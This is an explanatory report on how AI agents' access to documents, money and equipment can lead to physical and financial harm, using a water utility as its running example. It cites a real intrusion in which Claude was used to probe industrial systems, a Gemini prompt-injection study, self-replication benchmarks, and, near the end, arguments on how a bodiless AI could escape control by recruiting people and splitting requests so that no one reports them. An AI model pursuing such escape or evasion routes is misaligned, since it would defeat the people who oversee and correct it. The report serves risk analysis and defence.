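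The test is good evidence that a plant can no longer count on an intruder needing days to find its controllers. It doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed, because Help Net Security doesn't report the number of attempts or the share that failed. Changing the default passwords would also have closed some of the routes. Moving an idle robotic arm doesn't show that an attacker could damage a process that has its own interlocks and staff on site who can switch it off. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest, since its *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* advertises security testing at the Chantilly laboratory.

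Attackers can already cause physical disruption without such models. Over six months they disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and put a British gas-turbine plant out of action for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed any of these incidents to AI.

### The Monterrey intrusion

A real water utility resisted attack better than the testbed did. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several Mexican government organisations, including the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes what the company learned from more than 350 files recovered from the campaign, most of them malicious scripts that the models had written.

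The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and asked Claude to gather information about it. Claude found a server connecting the office network to the industrial systems. Nobody had told Claude anything about industrial control, but it recognised the server as a strategically important target. It then tried to log in with many likely passwords. All the attempts failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

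Dragos concluded that the models gave the attacker no new industrial capabilities. They did make the control systems easier to notice for someone who had come to steal data and showed no meaningful knowledge of such systems. The models contributed more in Booz Allen's laboratory, where they got in and took control of equipment. The password check stopped Claude before it had to show any understanding of pumps or pipes, so the Monterrey incident is little evidence of what it would have done past the login. Dragos's conclusion is also based on models available by February 2026, and later ones may do better.

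A password check like Monterrey's would not have stopped an intruder who took over the office agent while the gateway's password was still in a file the agent could open.

### How many industrial AI systems can send commands

In a 2026 survey, the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, asked industrial organisations about their use of AI. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026) reports that 26% of operational AI deployments can write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. Another 26% of respondents were unsure whether theirs could.

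Only 37% of the organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control, so the 26% doesn't mean that a quarter of industrial firms let AI control machinery. If each of that 37% had one system, at most about 10% of all the organisations (0.37 × 0.26) would have AI that they know can send commands. Counting every unsure answer as a yes would raise that to about 19%.

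Both figures are rough. The report on the survey doesn't give the number of respondents or the wording of the questions, and it is not entirely clear whether "another 26%" counts deployments or people. The SANS Institute presented the results jointly with OPSWAT, which sells security products to industrial sites. Many of the systems are probably not software agents in the sense used here. For example, a program that learns a furnace's most efficient temperature and sets it can write to a control system without a language model or any tools.

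The unsure answers may be the survey's most useful result. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the report, explains that such a system usually involves an AI platform, a cloud host and the vendor of the automation equipment, and that no single party documents whether the combination can send commands. An organisation that is unsure can't fill in the grade column of a register without testing the system.

### Recommended checks

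Hoffman recommends checking values that an AI system proposes against the equipment's specifications, as control systems already do with values that operators type. Software between the AI and the controller should reject anything outside the equipment's limits and cap how fast a value can change. It should also flag values outside the normal operating range, even if the equipment could tolerate them, and require a person to approve any change related to safety.

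*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* gives more general advice. The US cybersecurity agency CISA published this voluntary guidance in December 2025 with eight partner agencies from the US and six other countries. The guidance tells operators to consider whether an established technology would meet their need before they choose AI. It also says that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in industrial plants, because they can invent plausible but false information.

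CISA uses the Purdue Model to sort an industrial company's equipment and computers into levels. Sensors and motors are at level 0, controllers at level 1, the screens and software that supervise a process at level 2, and site-wide supervision at level 3. The business network occupies levels 4 and 5. Language models are typically used at levels 4 and 5, on data exported from the lower levels, while the AI used nearer the machinery mostly predicts faults. The utility's office agent belongs on the business network, but its two equipment connections reach the controllers at level 1.

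The agencies prefer to keep the levels apart with one-way transfers. The industrial network sends out the data the AI needs, but the AI has no standing access to that network. In the strictest version, the hardware can only transmit from the industrial side, so no password or programming error can open a way back. The drawback is that the AI can't control anything, even when its command would be useful.

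If an AI system has active control, the agencies advise keeping a person involved in decisions, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also recommend safe operating bounds for each device, logs that distinguish the AI's actions from those of other users, and tests on equipment that isn't in service. If the AI fails or performs badly, the process should revert to conventional automation or manual control.

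Some of this advice can be hard to combine. Manual control is a good fallback only if staff still know how to do it, and CISA warns that people who rely heavily on AI may lose those skills. The 16 hours at Minot depended on people who knew how to run the plant without its server, and a utility would have to practise to keep that ability. False alarms from an AI system can also distract the operators who are supposed to supervise it.

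### Applying the checks to the calendar and the gateway

Suppose that the station with the shared calendar has the tank described above, except that the schedule decides when the pump runs instead of the start and stop levels. The float switch still works. The utility could apply the four main checks like this:

| Check | Shared calendar (one station) | Equipment gateway (12 controllers) |
|---|---|---|
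| Range limit | Reject schedules that leave the pump off for more than four hours | Accept stop levels only between 3.5 and 4.2 m |
| Cap on rate of change | Allow at most four pump starts an hour | Move a level target by at most 0.1 m an hour, and close valves over at least ten minutes |
| Human sign-off | A planner confirms each change to the schedule | The control room confirms each command |
| One-way link | The control room sends the schedule to the calendar, and the station ignores edits made there | The office receives a copy of the readings and can't send anything back |

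With the calendar's range limit, the level would fall by at most 1.6 metres in four hours. A full tank would then be at 2.4 metres, still above the low-level alarm. The limit on starts protects the motor, which can overheat if it starts too often. Both checks have to run in the station's control software, because the agent could otherwise edit them along with the schedule.

The gateway's range limit would reject the mistaken stop level of 40 metres, but it would not block an ordinary stop command, because "off" is a normal state for a pump. The danger is that all 12 controllers could receive harmless-looking commands in the same minute. Knight Capital's trades were dangerous for the same reason. The utility could let the agent stop only one pump at a time and make each stop command expire after 30 minutes unless the control room renews it. Even if nobody noticed the stopped pump, the level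 in a tank like this one would fall by only 0.2 metres before the pump returned to automatic control.

Human sign-off should work better here than for the parts orders, because an office agent would rarely have a good reason to command a pump. The control room would see few requests and could read each one properly. The operator also needs a way to check the agent's claim, such as a pressure gauge that doesn't depend on the sensor the agent relies on, because otherwise she has only the agent's description of the pump to go on.

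One-way links are the best choice for this agent. Its job is paperwork, so it needs to know that a pump is failing but doesn't need to stop the pump. CISA gives a similar example of a maintenance system that reads equipment data and makes recommendations. With one-way links, the agent could only read through the gateway, and editing the calendar would only change a record.

The utility could no longer have the agent stop a failing pump at night. If the fault develops over hours, the agent can alert the engineer on call. If the motor is about to burn out, a thermal cut-out will stop it faster than an agent could, without a connection to the office.

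## Tracing how one grade of access leads to another

Suppose the water utility installs both one-way links. The register now lists no connection that can command equipment, and its highest grade is transacting. But an engineer has saved the equipment gateway's password in a handover note, which the agent can open through one of its document connections. The gateway's manufacturer also runs a support website, which reaches the gateway over a mobile connection that the one-way link doesn't cover. The agent can open this site in its browser, and anyone who logs in with the password can send commands.

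Every entry in the register is still correct. The document connection only reads, and nobody has linked the browser to a pump. The agent can stop a pump only by using both connections together, so the utility won't find the danger by grading each one separately.

### Drawing the graph

An access graph is a diagram of points joined by arrows. Each point is something the agent can do, and each arrow is a step that makes something further possible. Security engineers use similar diagrams, called attack graphs, to plan how to defend networks.

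The drawing starts with one point for each connection in the register. For each point, the utility asks what the agent could do next with what it gets there, such as a password, some money or an operator's trust. Each answer adds an arrow and perhaps a new point, and the drawing is finished when going through the points again adds nothing. The agent can reach the highest grade of any point in the drawing, which may be higher than the grade of every connection in the register. Some steps need two things at once. For example, logging in to the support website takes both the password and a browser, so removing either one prevents it.

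Arrows can also pass through people. A connection's grade depends only on what happens before the first person who is free to decide otherwise. The graph continues past her, because people usually do what a plausible message asks, but the arrow should say who she is and whether she could realistically refuse. Here are some of the utility's arrows:

| From | To | What the step needs | Who could refuse |
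|---|---|---|---|
| Reading internal documents | Having the gateway's password | The saved note | Nobody |
| Having the gateway's password | Logging in to the support website | A browser, and a password that still works | Nobody, unless the manufacturer checks who is logging in |
| Logging in to the support website | Stopping a pump | The pump controller's own password | Nobody |
| Emailing the control room | Stopping a pump | An operator who believes the email | The operator |
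| Booking a contractor | Closing a valve by hand | A job within the £2,000 limit | The contractor |

The first three arrows lead from reading to actuating without anyone's cooperation. With the last two, the agent gets a physical result only if someone else agrees to produce it. Similar steps have happened in real events, although three of the cases below predate agents built on language models.

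### The Associated Press hoax

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press news agency and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index of US shares fell 143 points and recovered once it became obvious that the report was untrue, according to The Conversation's *Why the AP hack is likely to happen again*. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* reports that the companies in the S&P 500, a broader index, lost $136.5 billion in value.

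Posting a message is a record change, but this tweet led to a wave of binding sales. Shane Shook, who investigates security breaches, told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that trading programs read news feeds and give extra weight to combinations of words such as "White House" and "bomb". He said the programs reacted to the tweet without human intervention.

Nobody knows how much of the fall came from such programs. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* warns that the event's speed and the algorithms' secrecy make causal claims difficult. The Conversation also blames human traders, who should have been better than software at noticing signs of a fake, such as odd capital letters. Fox Business' *Speed traders eyed after Twitter hack attack* reports that a week after the hoax, the chairman of the main US derivatives regulator said it underscored the need to look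 at regulating automated trading.

The human traders could have refused to sell. Nobody could refuse the automated sales as they happened, but the firms had decided in advance to let their programs trade on the news, and they could have required confirmation from a second source. The hackers could not choose which shares were sold or at what price. Being able to provoke transactions therefore gives less control than holding a bank login, even when the sums are far larger.

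A second source helps only if it did not get its information from the first. In April 2025 a false headline about a 90-day pause in US tariffs spread on X, where an account with more than 850,000 followers repeated it. NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market* (2025) reports that analysts on the television channel CNBC began discussing the pause on air, and that the news agency Reuters then published a headline citing CNBC. Stock markets swung by $2.4 trillion in ten minutes. A program that waited for both CNBC and Reuters to report the pause would have counted the same mistake twice. Staff at either organisation could have stopped the mistake from spreading further by checking with the White House, which denied the report.

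### fast16

False information can also change what engineers do. In April 2026 the security company SentinelOne published the first account of fast16, the malware from about 2005 that corrupted engineers' simulations of explosions. Symantec's *Fast16* concluded that the malware was almost certainly meant to sabotage nuclear weapons research. The malware sent no commands to machinery, so it could affect a physical design only through engineers who relied on the corrupted results.

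The malware also spread between computers on the same network. *Researchers Uncover Pre-Stuxnet fast16* (The Hacker News, 2026) quotes SentinelOne's researchers, who concluded that the attackers wanted every computer in a facility to give equivalent wrong answers. Repeating a calculation on a colleague's machine would then have seemed to confirm the result. A physical experiment, or a computer that had never been on that network, would have been a better check.

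It is unclear whether the engineers noticed that their simulation results were distorted. Help Net Security writes that there was no sign of anything wrong, but Symantec, which examined the malware, is less sure. The malware changed only some of the values, so an expert might have seen that these no longer fitted the rest. The attackers also appear to have added support for an older version of the simulation software after a newer one, possibly because the engineers had gone back to the older version when the results looked odd. Symantec calls this evidence anecdotal, and it could have other explanations. The engineers were free to distrust the simulations, but they would then have lost time looking for the fault. Symantec thinks the malware probably delayed the work either way.

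The office agent could accidentally mislead the utility's planners in the same way. Its report builder writes the monthly figures for water use, and the planners might use them to decide how long each pump should run. If the figures are too low, a tank could run short at the weekend. A planner will find the error by reading the flow meter at the station, but recalculating from the same folder will repeat it.

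### Assistants, laboratories and hired workers

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, showed on their own accounts that a message could make Google's Gemini assistant operate home equipment when the user had only asked an ordinary question. Google later added more confirmations for sensitive actions. Without a confirmation, a user can't refuse an action because she doesn't know it is about to happen. The company that makes the assistant can refuse on her behalf, but only if it has built in a check beforehand.

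Physical work is also for sale, for example from a cloud laboratory, which is an automated laboratory that customers run remotely through software. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes connecting GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory owned by the biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks to find a cheaper mixture of ingredients for making a protein without living cells. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, robots prepared and measured them, and the results went back to GPT-5 for the next round. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, reports that the robots tested 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates over six rounds. The best mixture cut the cost from $698 to $422 per gram of protein.

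People still did much of the work. Ginkgo's staff wrote the protocols that the robots followed, and they prepared, loaded and unloaded the materials. When GPT-5 proposed new ingredients, the team asked it to rank its suggestions and then obtained the ones that suppliers sold. The largest improvement came after GPT-5 gained internet access and a copy of the best earlier research, but by then staff had also improved two of the main ingredients. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) therefore cautions against crediting the AI with all of the gains.

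Software checked each design before the robots ran it and rejected any that broke the layout rules or that the equipment could not carry out. The team asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as they needed because some would fail. Two of the 480 plates still had basic flaws. On one, a mixture exceeded the permitted volume, and on the other, a mistake in GPT-5's code filled the plate with only two sugars. Smith and colleagues count this as a low error rate, which is fair, but the software mainly checked whether a design was valid and whether the robots could run it, while people had decided that the experiment was worth doing.

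GPT-5 did not pay for the work, because OpenAI and Ginkgo were partners. The experiment is good evidence that a model's designs can become physical work with little human handling, but it doesn't test whether a laboratory would accept an agent as a paying customer. Ginkgo's staff could have refused at several points, by declining to order an ingredient or load a plate. A laboratory that took orders from strangers would need to examine what each customer was trying to make, because checking an order's format would not reveal whether it was dangerous.

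Hiring a person is simpler. The utility's agent can already book contractors, and a website where agents hire people for errands would give it the same kind of access. A contractor can see the street and the valve and can turn down the job, but a booking from a regular customer gives him little reason to ask questions. The agent can therefore get a valve closed without any machinery of its own. Putting a named engineer's phone number on each job would make refusal more realistic, because a contractor with doubts could call someone who knows whether the valve should be closed.

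### Colonial Pipeline

A failure in office systems can stop machinery even if no intruder sends the machinery a command. Colonial Pipeline carries nearly half of the US East Coast's fuel. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on one of the company's office systems. According to *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021), the chief executive's statement to a congressional committee, the employee told the operations supervisor in the control centre, who ordered a halt to keep the malware from spreading to the network that runs the pipeline. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55 and had stopped all 5,500 miles of pipeline by 6:10. The company did not begin returning all its lines to service until the evening of 12 May, after days of panic buying and fuel shortages.

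The company allows every employee to stop work if safety is at risk but doesn't require it, so the supervisor could have kept the pipeline running. In practice, the company's attitude to risk left the supervisor little choice. The Washington Post (2021) quotes Blount as saying that even a one percent chance of criminals in the control system would justify a shutdown. Blount had an obvious interest in defending the decision, but it was reasonable, because nobody yet knew where the attackers had got in or how far they had gone, and a hostile command to a fuel pipeline could do far more damage than closing it for a few days.

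Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown* identifies the connections between Colonial's office and operations systems as a vulnerability. If the company had been sure that malware could not cross between them, the supervisor would have had much less reason to stop the pipeline. Colonial returned some lines to manual operation, but many of the older workers who knew how to do this had been retiring. The executives decided it would be faster to pay the ransom and restart the computerised controls.

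Blount believed the attackers had come in through an old remote-access profile that nobody was supposed to be using. The support website at the water utility is a similar leftover, and the handover note makes it usable. But the utility's agent could cause a shutdown without finding the website or the note. If it deleted hundreds of files one night by mistake, the staff might suspect an intruder and switch the stations to manual control. A graph built only from tools and passwords would omit this connection, which can be found by asking the control room staff what they would do if the office network failed tonight.

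### Calculating the chance of a path

The chance that an agent gets all the way along a path is the product of the chances of its steps:

chance of path = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃

Each *p* is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier ones have. Suppose the agent has a 0.5 chance in a given month of finding the handover note and trying the password. The password has a 0.4 chance of still working. If it works, the agent has a 0.2 chance of getting past the pump controller's own password. The chance that the agent stops a pump this way in that month is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04, or one in 25.

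The agent could also stop a pump by sending the control room a mistaken email. Say there is a 0.5 chance that it wrongly reports an overheating motor, a 0.4 chance that the operator believes the email, and a 0.2 chance that she then stops the pump without checking the temperature gauge. This path also has a 0.04 chance of succeeding. If the two paths are independent, meaning that the success of one doesn't change the chance of the other, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.04)² ≈ 0.078.

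If the support website passes each command to the control room for approval, and the staff wrongly approve one bad request in ten, the password path's chance of success falls to 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.004. The email path is unaffected, so the chance that at least one path succeeds falls by less than half, to 1 − 0.996 × 0.96, or about 0.044.

These calculations go badly wrong if the estimates treat each step separately and the steps share a password. The figure of 0.2 for the controller assumes that its password is different from the gateway's. If an engineer used the same one for both, an agent that has got into the gateway can also get into the controller, and the third step is practically certain. If the account that approves commands uses the same password too, the agent can approve its own request. The results for the password path are:

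| Who uses the gateway's password | Without approval | With approval |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway only | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| The gateway and the controller | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| The gateway, the controller and the approval account | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With approval in place, reusing one password in all three places raises the chance 50-fold, from 0.004 to 0.2. The graph looks the same in every row and has the same number of protections, so each arrow should have a label showing which password the step depends on.

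An estimate can also be too high if it treats paths that share a step as independent. If two notes in different folders contain the same gateway password, an agent can find the password in either place, but both paths fail if the password doesn't work. The chance of finding at least one note is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, so the chance of stopping a pump is 0.75 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.06, rather than the 0.078 calculated for independent paths.

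Time has a similar effect. If each month were an independent attempt, a path with a monthly chance of 0.04 would succeed at least once in a year with a chance of 1 − 0.96¹², or about 0.39. But if nobody changes the passwords, a password that fails in January will also fail in February. The agent will almost certainly find the note within the year, so the path's chance of success levels off near 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

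All of these inputs are guesses, and a utility would rarely have the data to do much better. They are more useful for comparing repairs than for predicting accidents. Halving the chance of any one step halves the chance of the whole path, whether that step's chance was 0.5 or 0.2, so it makes sense to start with the step whose chance costs least to halve.

### Closing the utility's paths

The handover note is the easiest step to remove, but somebody may have copied or emailed it. Changing the gateway's password makes every copy useless. The new password should differ from those of the controllers and the approval account, and it should be stored where the agent can't read it. The utility can also ask the manufacturer to keep remote support switched off until an engineer requests it, which would protect the pumps even if the new password leaked.

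After these repairs, transacting is the highest grade the agent can reach without anyone's help, which matches the register. The arrows that pass through people remain. The control room can weaken the email arrow by checking a gauge at the station before acting on any message from the agent. Because the links are one-way, staff have good reason to keep the pumps running if the office network fails.

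The utility needs to check the graph again whenever it adds a connection, because a new tool may use something an old one can already read. Forty connections form 780 pairs, so working backwards from the pumps is quicker than examining each pair. For each pump, an engineer can list the accounts that can command it, then the places where those accounts' passwords are stored, and then everyone and everything able to read those places. If the office agent is on the last list, it has a path to the pump that needs closing, even if its entries in the register look harmless.

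## Deciding which grade matters for which risk

Disconnecting the office agent from the pumps does nothing to stop it leaking customers' medical exemptions, and removing its bank login doesn't make the pumps safer. Before the utility pays for a safeguard, it needs to know which grade of access each harm depends on. Four questions give most of the answer:

- What is the lowest grade that suffices to cause the harm?
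- What obstacle remains for an agent that has that grade?
- How fast does the harm arrive?
- Can anyone reverse it?

"Lowest" follows the register's filing order: reading, record change, transacting, actuating. To find the lowest grade at which a harm is possible, the utility can imagine removing every connection above a given grade and ask whether the harm could still happen. If it could, the harm doesn't require the higher grades. The answer depends on who else is involved, because a person the agent has paid or deceived can supply a grade the agent lacks.

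| Harm | Lowest grade that suffices | Main remaining obstacle | How fast it arrives | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage and loss of privacy | Reading | Getting the information out | Seconds to hours | No |
| Fraud and theft | Transacting, or a record change that deceives someone who pays | Payment limits, checks on new payees | Seconds to days | Depends on the payment method |
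| Market instability | Transacting, by many agents at once | Differences between the agents, trading halts | Minutes | Prices may recover, but most trades stand |
| Injury and outages | Actuating, or a record change that misleads an operator | Interlocks, staff who check | Seconds to hours | Outages yes, injuries often not |
| Biological misuse | Reading, if a skilled person does the laboratory work | Skill, materials, equipment | Weeks or longer | No |
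| Software that copies itself | Transacting, to rent computers | Model files, money, identity checks | Unknown | Only if someone finds every copy |
| Loss of human control | Disputed | People who can refuse access | Disputed | Possibly not |

### Espionage and fraud

An agent working for a spy needs only read access, because it can report what it finds to the spy, as OpenAI's agent could have done with the files it copied from Australia's Medicare portal. An agent working for the victim also needs a way to send the information out. Stein mentions commercial agents whose mistakes exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and blames such accidents on tools that can act, such as email and code runners. Even without those tools, an agent can send text out in a web search, so limiting what it can read is the more reliable safeguard.

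Theft requires a transaction, but the agent doesn't have to make it. An agent that can only send messages could email customers the wrong bank details, and the customers would make the payments. This is slower, and each customer might notice the fraud. An agent that can pay directly doesn't have to convince anyone. Stein notes that criminals have manipulated agents into transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, and with such transfers there is no bank to ask for the money back. To prevent fraud, then, the utility should first look at its transacting connections, starting with those whose payments become final soonest.

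### Market instability

One firm's software can disrupt trading, as Knight Capital's did, but central banks worry more about many agents making the same trade at once. Suppose 100 firms each run a trading agent. In any given minute an agent is as likely to buy as to sell, and its order has a standard deviation (a typical size) of £1 million. If the correlation between any two agents' orders is ρ, the standard deviation of all the orders combined is:

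£1 million × √(100 × (1 + 99ρ))

With independent agents (ρ = 0), most purchases and sales cancel out, leaving £10 million. If the agents always do the same thing (ρ = 1), the net total is £100 million. Even a correlation of 0.2 gives about £46 million, more than four times the independent figure. No firm's own controls would detect the difference, because each agent's orders are the same size in all three cases.

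It is unclear how strongly real agents would correlate. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) placed language models in experimental markets and found that their strategies varied less than people's, which would raise ρ. But the models also relied more on an asset's fundamental value and did not produce the large price bubbles that human traders do. Agents like these might keep prices sensible in ordinary times but still all sell together if the same news lowered their estimates of an asset's value.

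The Bank of England has become steadily more concerned about agents in finance. In April, Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, told a parliamentary committee that financial firms had not yet adopted agents in a way that threatened the whole system, but that the risk could rise rapidly (Breeden, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). In June, she warned that agents reacting alike to the same trigger could amplify volatility in a crisis (Breeden, *Agents of change*, 2026). In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, added that trading agents could collude (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). In its assessment that month, the committee also examined agents at different institutions responding to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous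 financial AI*, 2026).

These are warnings about what could happen. The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey of UK financial firms in October. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full survey had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Stein likewise describes the structural risks of agents as mostly theoretical so far. Better evidence may come from *Project Logos*, in which the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are simulating a market where language models manage portfolios. They plan to compare the models with simpler rule-based traders and find out what makes them act alike.

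Payments could cause similar trouble, and Stein raises "agent bank runs" as a possible example. Suppose a bank has 2 million customers, and 5% of them use an agent that moves their savings whenever it sees a reason to. If those 100,000 agents each withdraw £8,000 after the same alarming headline, the bank loses £800 million of deposits within minutes. Every withdrawal is lawful and within its limit. Only someone who can see all of them together can respond, so Breeden raises the idea of a control that would limit or stop trading across a whole market.

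A market can also fall without any agent trading, as it did after the false Associated Press tweet of 2013.

### Injury and outages

An agent can cause physical harm by commanding equipment or by misleading the people who run it. Which matters more depends mainly on how quickly the harm happens. An operator who receives a false report while a tank slowly empties has hours to check a gauge, but nobody has time to check when a valve closes too fast. For sudden harms, the utility should therefore concentrate on actuating connections. For slow harms, it should also focus on the information its operators rely on.

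Hospitals have the same problem. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a medical AI that suggests diagnoses for a doctor to review with one that gives treatment through connected devices. An agent that edits the dose on a patient's chart falls between the two. The agent is only changing a record if a nurse judges the dose before giving it, but it is controlling equipment if an infusion pump follows the chart automatically.

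An agent can cause an accident at a plant without understanding the process the plant runs, so the difficulty of sabotaging a plant is a poor reason to give an office agent control of plant equipment.

### Biological misuse

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether beginners can carry out laboratory procedures that a language model can explain. Of 153 people with little laboratory experience, 77 could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off, and 76 could use only the internet. The participants worked without guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that resemble the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they worked with is not known to cause disease.

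Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%).

The trial was too small to show that the models were useless. With only nine successes in total, its results are consistent with the models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rate they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Other results favoured the models. In growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks, 69% of the model group succeeded against 55% of the internet group, and the model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a benefit of about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

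The trial shows that most beginners were still a long way from success even with good information. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because skills such as keeping cells uncontaminated are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Models seem to help much more with writing plans. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which non-experts wrote plans for recovering a virus. Those who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan compared with those who used only the internet. The two studies set different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but writing a plan and carrying it out are clearly different obstacles.

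Hong and colleagues say their results should not be used as a worst-case estimate. The models date from mid-2025, and later ones may give better advice. People with laboratory training might also gain more, because they could recognise a wrong answer. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

The trial also didn't test the effect of having money to spend. An agent that can pay could hire someone with the skill or order work from an automated laboratory such as the one Ginkgo Bioworks runs. Reading is therefore the lowest sufficient grade only if a skilled person is already willing to do the work. Otherwise the agent needs to transact, and customer checks by suppliers and laboratories become the main obstacle.

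### Software that copies itself

Some researchers worry that an agent could keep itself running against its owner's wishes and copy itself to other computers. It would need a copy of its model's files and money to rent powerful computers, which companies already offer over the internet, so it would not need machinery of its own. Renting is a contract, so this risk starts at the transacting grade, unless the agent breaks into other people's computers and installs itself there.

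Lacking the model's files would be enough to stop many agents. The utility's agent, for example, sends text to a model on the provider's servers and has no copy of the model. An agent that runs on an open-weight model doesn't face this obstacle, because anyone can download the model's files.

An agent that runs on rented machines has to keep paying for them. If a suitable machine rents for $15 an hour, running one copy for 30 days costs $10,800. A copy that earns less than that will stop when its savings run out, and each copy has to earn more than its rent to multiply. The shop agent in Anthropic's first Project Vend trial lost about $200 in its month of trading, though later versions mostly made a profit.

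Banks and some computing companies also check who their customers are. In *RepliBench* (2025), Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested agents on 20 groups of tasks that self-copying software would need to manage, including identity checks and renting computers. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the groups. This is a low standard, because a model that succeeds in 7% of single attempts would meet it (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52), and a real bank might block an applicant long before the tenth attempt. The models struggled with the identity checks and with keeping copies running reliably.

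The UK AI Security Institute later reported that, on 11 of the groups, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. The models did best at simplified versions of getting money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves onto the new machines and staying there. The institute judged them unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing. It also had no evidence at that point of models trying to copy themselves unprompted.

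Those results are more than a year old. Breeden cites an estimate that the length of the software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every four months by 2024, so the weakness at the later stages may have shrunk considerably. Passing identity checks depends less on the model's skill, but an agent could avoid them by persuading a real person to open the account. How easily it could find such a person is central to the dispute over losing control.

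### Whether an agent needs a body to escape human control

Loss of human control would mean that people could no longer correct or switch off AI systems acting against their wishes. Researchers disagree about whether a program could cause this without its own robots or weapons.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) that an AI could act on the physical world without controlling equipment itself. He imagined an AI far more intelligent than people that works out how to build microscopic machinery from biological molecules. It emails its designs to a laboratory that makes such molecules to order, then finds one person it can pay, blackmail or fool into mixing the molecules the laboratory ships. From there the AI builds better tools for itself. The AI would need extraordinary skill to do this, though its human helper would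 need very little.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued that AIs could defeat humanity even without extraordinary intelligence. Because training a model takes far more computing power than running it, he estimated that whoever trained the first AI with human-level skills could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. Those copies could earn money and recruit human allies through pay, threats, deception or promises. The allies could rent property and servers in their own names, so the authorities would see only human owners.

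Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagree in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish capability from power (the ability to change one's surroundings) and argue that people can limit an AI's power even if they can't limit its capability. Organisations seldom give a new system control over anything important until it has proved reliable in less important work, so they should discover a badly behaved one early. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

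One way to test these arguments is to list the people an AI without a body would still need, and ask how easily it could replace each one who refused:

| Helper | What the AI needs | Possible replacements | What could make them all refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | A few hours of manual work | Thousands in a large city | Very little, if the job looks ordinary |
| Computing company | Machines to run on | Many | Shared identity checks |
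| Bank | An account | Many | Money-laundering rules |
| Biological laboratory | Materials or experiments | Fewer | Screening of orders and customers |
| Control-room operator | A command to a pump | A handful at each utility | A rule to check the gauge first |
| Maker of advanced chips | New hardware | Very few | A government order |

Suppose each person the AI asks has a 1% chance of agreeing. If the AI needs one particular operator, its chance of success is 1%. If any of 300 contractors will do, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. This supports Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, because one refusal makes little difference when the AI can ask somebody else. But if all 300 would refuse for the same reason, asking more of them doesn't help.

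People who refuse can also raise the alarm. If the AI asks people one at a time, each has a chance *p* of agreeing, and each who refuses has a chance *r* of reporting the request, then the chance that someone agrees before anyone reports it is:

*p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*)

With *p* at 1% and *r* at 5%, the result is about 17%, no matter how many people are available. An agent that sends all its requests at once, or splits the work into jobs that each look innocent, would be much less likely to be reported in time.

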